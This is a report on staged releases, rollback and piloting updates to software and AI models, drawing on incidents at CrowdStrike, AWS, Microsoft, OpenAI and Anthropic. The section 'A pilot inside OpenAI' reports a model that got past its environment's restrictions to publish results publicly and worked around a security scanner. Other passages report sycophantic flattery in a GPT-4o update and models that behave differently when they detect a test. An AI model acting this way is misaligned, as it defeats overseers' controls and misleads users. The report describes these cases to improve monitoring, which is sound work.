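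The operator therefore has to stop the agent's scheduled work, withdraw its access and review a log of everything it did. Some actions can be reversed. The operator can try to cancel an order, for example, though the supplier may refuse or charge a fee. Other actions, such as publishing a confidential document, can't be undone. The log should be stored where the agent can't edit it, and during the pilot a person should approve any action that can't be reliably undone.

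A device that no longer starts can't receive the old version. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file in 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed needed repairs by hand. A device can recover without such repairs if it keeps the old version alongside the new one and switches back automatically after, say, three failed starts. The code that switches back has to run before the updated software does, or the same crash will disable it.

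### Changing a data format in two phases

AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* reports that the most common obstacle to rollback at Amazon was a protocol change, meaning a change in how programs write data or exchange messages, such as starting to compress saved files.

Changing a single number can make two versions of a program incompatible. Suppose two servers send each other a signal every five seconds and close the connection if none arrives in time. A patch changes the interval to ten seconds. Servers running the same version still work together, but an old server will keep disconnecting from a patched one. A reviewer could easily approve that change, whether a person or a model wrote it.

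AWS's solution is to split the change into two releases, each of which the operator can undo.

| Step | Machines can read | Machines write | If the operator rolls back one release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Old format | Old format | Not needed |
| Prepare | Old and new | Old format | Safe, because no new-format data exists |
| Activate | Old and new | New format | Safe, because the prepared version reads both |

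For the signal interval, the first release makes every server tolerate 10 seconds of silence, and the second makes them send less often.

The operator can't undo both releases once new data exists. AWS therefore usually waits a few days between them, until a return to the original version seems unlikely. It also checks that every server has received the first release, because many deployment tools report success when only a minimum number have. If 30 of the 10,000 machines missed it and every request read one new-format record, 0.3% of requests would fail after activation. That is 3 million failures a day, so one day would use up the invented service's error budget for 30 days.

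The code that reads the old format has to stay until a background job has rewritten every old record. A team that lets a model remove code that looks unused should clearly mark the old-format code.

Some changes need only one release. For example, the new version can add a field straight away if the old version ignores unknown fields and preserves them when it saves a record.

AWS tests the transition between versions in a realistic environment. Engineers update about half the servers, then the rest, and then roll back in the same way, running every function at each stage. In earlier tests, either each service had only one server or the team updated all the servers at once, so the old and new versions never ran together and the tests missed faults. When a change spans several services, engineers first update the programs that read the data, and they roll those programs back last.

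### When the deployment system is at fault

All these methods depend on the system that installs software. On 28 September 2020, a defect in Microsoft's system caused an outage of Azure Active Directory, the service people used to sign in to Microsoft 365 and many other companies' applications. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis for this week's big Microsoft 365 login* (2020) reproduces Microsoft's report.

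Updates to the service normally passed through five rings over several days. The first ring contained no customer data, and the second contained only Microsoft's own users. Engineers targeted an update at the first ring. The update crashed on startup, which would have harmed nobody if it had stayed in that ring. But a latent defect prevented the deployment system from interpreting the metadata that specified where updates should go, so it sent the update to all the rings at once. For most of the outage, only 17% of sign-in attempts in the Americas succeeded.

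The same defect had corrupted the metadata that automatic rollback needed. The times below come from Microsoft's report.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|
| 21:25 to 21:30 | Monitoring detected the failure | Up to 5 |
| 21:30 to 22:02 | Engineers found the cause | 32 |
| 22:02 to 22:47 | Automatic rollback failed, and engineers prepared a manual one | 45 |
| 22:47 to 23:59 | Engineers changed the configuration by hand | 72 |
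| 23:59 to 00:23 | Enough servers recovered for normal service | 24 |

Detection took at most 5 of the 178 minutes. Microsoft wrote that it took steps to revert the change within minutes, but according to its timeline, the automatic rollback started 37 minutes into the outage.

The operator should stage and test new versions of the deployment system, just like the software it installs. Each new version should first go to one cell, where it can deploy and undo harmless changes for a week. Tests should also run it with metadata that is missing, damaged or contradictory, and pass only if it deploys nothing.

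A separate limit on how many machines can update at once would also help. Suppose each machine in the hypothetical service must ask an independent program for permission before installing an update, and that program allows only 100 machines in the first hour. A targeting mistake would then reach at most 1% of the machines in that hour. The limit works only if the program doesn't read the same metadata as the deployment system. Otherwise, one corrupted record could cause both to fail.

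Microsoft changed its rollback system so that it could restore earlier metadata, and ran broader and more frequent rollback drills. Frequent drills matter because a broken rollback tool can go unnoticed until someone needs it. If the tool is equally likely to break on any day, the fault goes unnoticed for an average of six months with yearly drills and two weeks with monthly drills.

Engineers restored service in 2020 by bypassing the deployment system, so a manual route is essential, but it is also dangerous. Tiwari and colleagues describe how, on 9 October 2025, engineers manually cleaning up faulty metadata in Azure Front Door bypassed the protection system that had been blocking it. The metadata spread beyond the first test sites and caused failures, mainly in Europe and Africa. Microsoft now sends cleanup work through the normal stages and health checks. An emergency route that has to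 skip the deployment system could still start with a few machines and pause for a minute before continuing.

Recovery tools shouldn't depend on the service they repair. ZDNET noted that customers locked out in 2020 couldn't read Microsoft's updates because the dashboards also required them to sign in. During the worldwide Front Door outage of 29 October 2025, engineers had to route the Azure management portal around Front Door at 17:26 UTC to restore administrators' access, according to InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025).

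### Why rollback loses value with age

The defect that caused the November 2026 outage had entered service in July. Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna wrote that the company's normal rollback tools and feature flags "were unable to quickly revert the change", iTnews reports. Engineers instead built an update that returned the code to its earlier state.

Lamanna gave only the defect's age as the reason, but age makes a rollback harder in several ways. On the day of a release, engineers can start by checking the newest change, but months later they have to find the faulty one among all the others. By then they may have shut down the old version and deleted the feature flag, and later code may rely on the faulty change.

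The last problem grows quickly in the invented service, where the team makes 50 changes a day. If each new change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of depending on a particular old one, the chance that at least one does is 5% after a day, 30% after a week, 78% after a month and more than 99% after 100 days. Returning the whole service to its state of 100 days ago isn't realistic either, because that would undo 5,000 other changes, including security fixes.

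Older changes can sometimes still be rolled back. In the gateway incident of 30 September 2026, Microsoft traced part of the trouble to a previously deployed change that had slowed a shared system. Engineers needed more than three hours after the first alarm to find the change and one hour to undo it, including a check in one region before the rollback reached the others.

Operators can't keep every flag forever, because ten on/off flags already give 1,024 combinations of settings. The flags worth keeping longest are those for changes that could fail under rare conditions, such as code that handles connections or failover. Once a month, the team can also ask a model to prepare a reversal of each such change and run it through the tests, to learn before an outage if the reversal no longer works.

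### Bringing servers back without another collapse

Microsoft's repaired servers failed again in November 2026 because users had kept trying to connect, and the first ones to return received traffic meant for many more servers.

In the invented gateway of 10,000 machines, each machine fails above 1.3 times its normal load. Suppose all have failed, and retries have raised demand to 1.5 times normal.

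| Machines repaired | Load on each if all traffic returns | Share of traffic to admit for a normal load |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 times normal | 7% |
| 5,000 | 3 times normal | 33% |
| 8,000 | 1.9 times normal | 53% |
| 10,000 | 1.5 times normal | 67% |

Even after every machine is repaired, accepting every request would cause another collapse. The operator has to refuse a third of requests quickly, telling clients to wait before retrying, until demand falls.

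Repaired machines start outside the load balancer's list, and the operator adds them back one group at a time. The operator gives each group a small share of traffic while its caches fill, and raises that share only while response times stay steady. In the Azure Active Directory outage, engineers also added servers before the repair took effect because they expected a rush of returning users.

Work that users don't repeat, such as queued email, also needs spare capacity. If the backlog equals one hour of normal traffic and the machines run at 1.2 times their normal load, clearing it takes five hours. Microsoft gave its queue more time to clear by extending the retry period for delayed messages from 24 to 48 hours, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

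The size of each group is a compromise between speed and risk. Every Microsoft server had to leave service, restart, receive the corrective update, restart again and rejoin, so updating them in small groups would have taken a long time. Engineers sometimes updated more than half of a region's servers at once. That was probably reasonable when most of those servers were already down, but a mistake in the corrective update would have reached all of them together.

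Automatic restarts can keep a service down. In the Swedish incident, a health check restarted any copy of a program that couldn't connect to its database. The database was healthy, but the network had run out of connections, so copies kept restarting and the remaining ones received more traffic. Adding copies and computing power didn't solve the problem. Engineers changed the check at 15:40 UTC so that it no longer required a remote connection, and service recovered within 18 minutes. A check that triggers restarts should test only for faults that a restart can fix.

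## Piloting an update to an AI model

The server logs an error when the connection patch breaks a request, and a health check counts those errors. The health check would miss a model's wrong answer because the server logs it as a success.

A worse model can even improve the software measurements. It answers faster if it spends less time reasoning, and it uses less processor time if it gives up on hard questions. An operator who checked only crashes, errors, speed and cost might widen the release of a worse model sooner than that of a good one.

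Suppose the invented service now runs an AI assistant, and a typical conversation takes 10 requests. The service handles 100 million conversations a day, so a 1% pilot handles 1 million. An update raises the share of conversations that contain a seriously wrong answer from 1% to 2%. The pilot then produces 10,000 extra bad conversations a day without failing any check on crashes, errors or speed.

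### Signals of answer quality

The operator needs other evidence of whether the answers have got worse, and every available signal has a bias.

| Signal | When it arrives | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down | At once | Few people rate answers, and they may favour ones that agree with them |
| Retries, such as rephrased questions | Within minutes | A convincing wrong answer causes no retry |
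| Graded samples of real conversations | Within hours | Graders look for known faults and misjudge some answers |
| Expert testers | Within days | They hold few conversations, and taste affects their judgement |
| Task outcomes, such as whether the customer's problem stayed solved | After days or weeks | Many conversations have no recorded outcome, and other events affect the rest |

If one conversation in 200 gets a rating, the 1% pilot collects 5,000 ratings a day. That is enough for a fairly precise average, but the average shows only how much the raters liked the answers. A drop in retries from 8% of conversations to 6% could also mean either that the answers improved or that users gave up sooner.

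Graded samples can reveal faults that users don't notice. Nobody can read a million conversations a day, so another language model usually does most of the grading, and its mistakes make changes harder to detect. Suppose the grader flags 80% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If 1% of conversations are bad, it flags 2.8% of all conversations, and if 2% are bad, it flags 3.6%. The true rate has doubled, but the measured rate has risen by only about a quarter.

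To have a 95% chance of detecting that rise and a 1% chance of a false alarm, the operator needs about 16,000 graded conversations from each group, or about 4,700 with a perfect grader. Either number is feasible. A bigger risk is that a grader built on a model similar to the one it grades will accept that model's mistakes.

Task outcomes are the closest measure of what the operator cares about, but most of them aren't known by the end of a one-day stage. Combining signals with different biases helps. For example, if ratings rise while more customers come back with the same problem, the model has probably become more pleasant but less useful.

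### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update of this kind to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version was sycophantic and flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fuller account. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that steer a model towards some answers and away from others during training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

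Before the release, the company ran four kinds of check:

1. Offline evaluations tested skills such as maths and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
2. Experienced staff talked with the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy.
3. Safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users, with some tests of high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
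4. A small A/B test measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users who tried the model seemed to like it.

OpenAI gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' unease and went ahead with the update. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Engineers changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

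The pilot measured whether people liked the answers, but there was no deployment test for sycophancy. A larger A/B test would only have measured the same preference more precisely. The update had also trained the model on users' ratings, and the A/B test then used ratings to judge it, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well.

A direct test could have been small. Suppose testers write conversations in which a user proposes a bad plan, and the old version endorses 10% of the plans while the new one endorses 30%. About 130 conversations per version would be enough to detect the difference.

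OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, announce even subtle updates, and let interested users give early feedback in an "alpha" phase.

Letting testers' doubts block a launch is sensible, but the rule is hard to apply without knowing how often testers feel uneasy about harmless updates, which OpenAI doesn't report. A workable compromise is to limit the release to a small group of users when testers are uneasy, ask the testers for examples, and write a graded check for whatever the examples have in common. The alpha phase may help less, because volunteers who enjoy trying new models could well enjoy a flattering one.

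### Anthropic's three faults of August 2025

A model can also get worse when nobody has changed it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software that ran its Claude models. The company's engineers ordinarily run benchmarks, check answers by hand and release changes to small canary groups first. Even so, users began to complain in early August, and the company didn't start investigating until late that month.

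| Fault | When | Share of requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| The system sent requests to the wrong type of server | From 5 August | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and 16% in the worst hour; at most 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock; under 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI |
| A wrong setting put stray characters into answers, such as Thai in an English reply | 25 August to 2 September | Not published; none on Amazon's or Google's platform |
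| A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration | From late August | Not published; none on Amazon's or Google's platform |

The misrouted requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing unintentionally sent many more requests there, and the worst hour came two days later. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Once the wrong server had answered a user, it was likely to answer that user's next messages too, so some people had a bad experience while others noticed nothing.

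An average over all requests would hardly have shown the fault, as with the connection patch at 1%. If the right servers give a poor answer to 10% of requests and the wrong ones to 20%, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall rate of poor answers only to 10.08%, and misrouting 16% raises it to 11.6%. To detect this fault, the operator has to measure each type of server separately.

The compiler, which translates engineers' code into machine instructions, had a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. A workaround from December 2024 hid the bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The model could answer a question correctly once and fail the next time,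 so a test that asked each question once could easily miss the bug.

Anthropic gives several reasons why it was slow to detect the faults. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer may still pass. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Each fault also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers didn't immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change.

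The company has since written evaluations that more reliably distinguish working software from broken software, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters. Simple checks like this one deserve more attention because they can detect some quality faults without judging the answers. For example, a count of short requests reaching servers meant for long ones would have revealed the misrouting.

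### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

Claude Code drew a second long run of complaints in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

| Dates | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code reasoned less by default, to reduce long waits | Users found it less intelligent |
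| 26 March to 10 April | After an idle hour, it was meant to delete its older reasoning once, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn | It became forgetful and repetitive |
| 16 to 20 April | A new line in the system prompt told it to keep its text short | It wrote worse code |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms varied widely with when people used the tool and which features they relied on, because each change affected a different slice of traffic. Willison (2026), an independent developer, observed that the complaints reflected real problems, although the models themselves did not cause them. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that users assumed the problem was their own. People who blame themselves are less likely to complain, so complaints are an unreliable measure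 of how many users a fault affects.

Anthropic does not say that a staged release caught any of the three changes. It has promised waiting periods and gradual rollouts for future changes that might make the model less capable, which suggests that these three had too little of either, or none. A proper pilot would have helped more with some of the changes than with others.

The first change was a deliberate trade-off. Internal tests had already shown that it made answers slightly less capable and waits much shorter, so a pilot designed to detect harm would only have confirmed what Anthropic knew. The company lacked evidence about which version users preferred, and an A/B test could have provided it. Counting how many people kept the new setting would have been misleading, because most users stayed with the default even after Anthropic made the alternative easier to find.

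The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Staff were a poor pilot group because they were running slightly different software from customers. An internal experiment made the bug hard to reproduce, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions. A pilot among customers could have revealed the bug if it included sessions left idle for more than an hour. An ordinary software measurement could have detected it, since the repeated deletions also stopped the system from reusing cached text. Anthropic believes this loss of caching is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

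The prompt change passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Detecting a drop in success rate from 70% to 67%, for example, takes about 7,700 tasks for each version. Far fewer are needed if both versions get the same tasks, because the operator can ignore every task on which the versions agree. If they disagree on 10% of tasks, about 1,800 tasks are enough.

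Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the public version. It has also promised gradual rollouts, but only for changes that someone recognises in advance might make the model less capable. The faulty deletion might not have qualified, because it was meant only to make resuming an old session quicker and cheaper.

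### Replaying old conversations

Shadow traffic is awkward for a chatbot because the user never sees the new version's answer and so can't reply to it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's alternative. OpenAI takes past conversations with identifying details removed, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next answer. A grading model then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these answers to forecast how often each will occur after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI runs the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast.

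Replay was tested on models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series and compared with tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. The comparison covered kinds of misbehaviour that both methods could measure and whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, and the other tests did so 54% of the time.

Replay was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's worked about as well overall, and replay was better in only 11 of 20 categories. Its worst error was on cases where the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between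 the replay system and the real one, some of which they have since fixed.

A model that can recognise a trial may behave differently during it. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations.

### Behaviour too rare for the pilot

Suppose an assistant does something harmful once in 10 million conversations.

| Conversations | Expected occurrences | Chance of at least one |
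|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 30 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 100 | Almost certain |

The invented service handles a billion conversations in ten days. By the rule of three, its 1% pilot would have to run for 30 days to have a 95% chance of including at least one case, and someone would still have to find it. A grader that reads 16,000 of the million pilot conversations in a day has only a 1.6% chance of reading a particular harmful one. The operator therefore needs an automatic monitor on every conversation to catch severe harms.

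The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues gets more information out of a small sample. A model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. They call the probability of the harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, *p*. If *n* users each send one query, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

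Most of this risk often comes from the few queries with the highest *p*, which is why the method extrapolates from those. It has four steps:

1. Estimate *p* for each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to a larger *n* and convert the score back to a probability.

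For example, suppose that one test query in 100 has a *p* of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a *p* of at least 1 in 10,000. Between these two points, −ln *p* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the trend follows a straight line, −ln *p* falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | −ln *p* for the worst query | Chance that it gets a harmful answer |
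|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

A test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no harmful answers, but its results predict that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

The main experiments used versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models and machine-written requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. But the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts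 were far off.

The method assumes that later queries will be of the same kind as the test queries, which fails if attackers adapt or users find new uses for the model. It also assumes that the ten highest scores reflect how extreme scores are distributed, and with only ten points, chance can skew the forecast. Forecasting from a pilot of 100,000 conversations to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of 10,000, ten times the largest factor in the paper's experiments.

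Very small probabilities are also hard to measure. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular harmful text directly from the model. To count every answer that contained useful instructions, they had to sample 100 to 500 answers per query. 500 answers are far too few to measure a *p* of 1 in 10,000, so an operator without access to the model's probabilities could apply the method only to queries that already fail fairly often.

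### A pilot inside OpenAI

Some failures appear only when a model works alone for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for such work. The model sometimes misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

On one task, the model was told to post its results only on an internal channel, but the task's rules called for publishing them on a public site. After trying for about an hour, the model got past the restrictions on its working environment and published them. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. On another task, the model worked around a security scanner that had blocked it. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

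OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures it observed. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs. A new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions instead of each action separately, and it can pause a session and alert the user. Users can also more easily inspect what the model has done.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. In July 2026, several weeks after the model's return, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

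The pause is good evidence that a limited pilot can reveal what tests miss. The evidence that the repairs work is weaker, because OpenAI gives no catch rate and the replayed tasks may have included incidents that guided the design of the safeguards, which would make the test easier. The pilot also didn't fully protect outsiders, since other people had copied the published results before OpenAI took them down.

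Long runs also make a pilot less informative, because it completes fewer of them. If 200 employees each run two-day sessions back to back for four weeks, they complete 2,800 sessions. If none has a serious failure, the operator can conclude only that such failures probably occur in fewer than one session in about 930. The sessions must also be as long as the ones customers will run, because even a thousand one-hour sessions can't show what a model does on its second day.

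### Effects that build up over weeks

A conversation can look harmless by itself and still be part of a harmful pattern. An assistant that agrees with everything may please a user on the first day but leave them dependent on it, or badly advised, two months later. OpenAI said in its first statement on GPT-4o that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A one-week pilot can't measure an effect that takes eight weeks to appear, however many users it includes.

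To measure such effects, the operator has to keep each user on one version. A customer of the invented service has about 10 conversations a day. If the service chose a version at random for each conversation, a 1% pilot would give that customer one conversation with the new version every ten days, and no habit could form. If the assistant saves notes about users, fixed assignment also keeps one version's notes from influencing the other version's answers.

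The operator must also keep counting users who leave. Suppose 800 of 1,000 pilot users are satisfied, and an update makes 100 of those 800 unhappy. If 200 of the 300 unhappy users then leave, 700 of the remaining 800 are satisfied. Satisfaction appears to have risen from 80% to 87.5%, although the update did only harm. Comparing everyone originally assigned to each version avoids this mistake.

Few companies would delay an update for two months, but a company can release it to most customers and keep a small control group on the old version. In the hypothetical service, 1% of customers is 100,000 people, enough to compare the versions after eight weeks. How often people return is a poor measure here, since a flattering assistant may bring them back more often. It would be better to ask a random sample from each group whether they acted on the assistant's advice and how it turned out.

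### When the traffic changes during the pilot

The questions people ask also change over several weeks. Williams and colleagues found that a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models. Some of that variation came from changes to the system prompt, so changes in the questions don't explain all of it.

A control group accounts for most of this variation, but it can't show how the update will handle next month's questions. A more capable model also changes what people ask. If the new version can edit videos, pilot users will start sending it videos and control users won't, so the two groups' requests will no longer be comparable.

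Waiting to deploy an update keeps the old model in use as it becomes out of date. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, simulated this problem with small prediction models on 13 streams of data, such as electricity and airline records. When a model's accuracy fell, their system could retrain it, alert a person or return to an earlier version. Each retrained model first handled 20% of the traffic, then all of it, with the old model kept available for rollback.

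When retraining took few resources, removing this pilot and the rollback that depended on it improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams. The pilot had rejected many retrained models that would have done better than the ageing ones they were meant to replace. It was also slow, because the correct answer for each prediction arrived 800 cases late. A full cycle of detecting a change, retraining and piloting took about 6,400 cases, but the electricity data seemed to change about every 1,700, so conditions had changed again by the time a new model passed.

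This result doesn't transfer directly to language models. The simulation weighted all wrong predictions equally, so preventing a rare disaster counted no more than preventing any other error. But it does show that a failed or prolonged pilot leaves users with the old version, which may be getting worse. If an assistant's old version doesn't know this month's new tax rules, the operator should count its wrong answers as harm caused by waiting.

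Sadeghian and colleagues also found that measuring accuracy more precisely during the pilot didn't reliably lead to better decisions. They argue that it matters more whether the pilot's cases resemble the ones that come next. For the invented service, a pilot in August includes few students, however carefully the operator grades it. Replaying conversations from the previous September through both versions would give some indication of how the update will handle the new school year.
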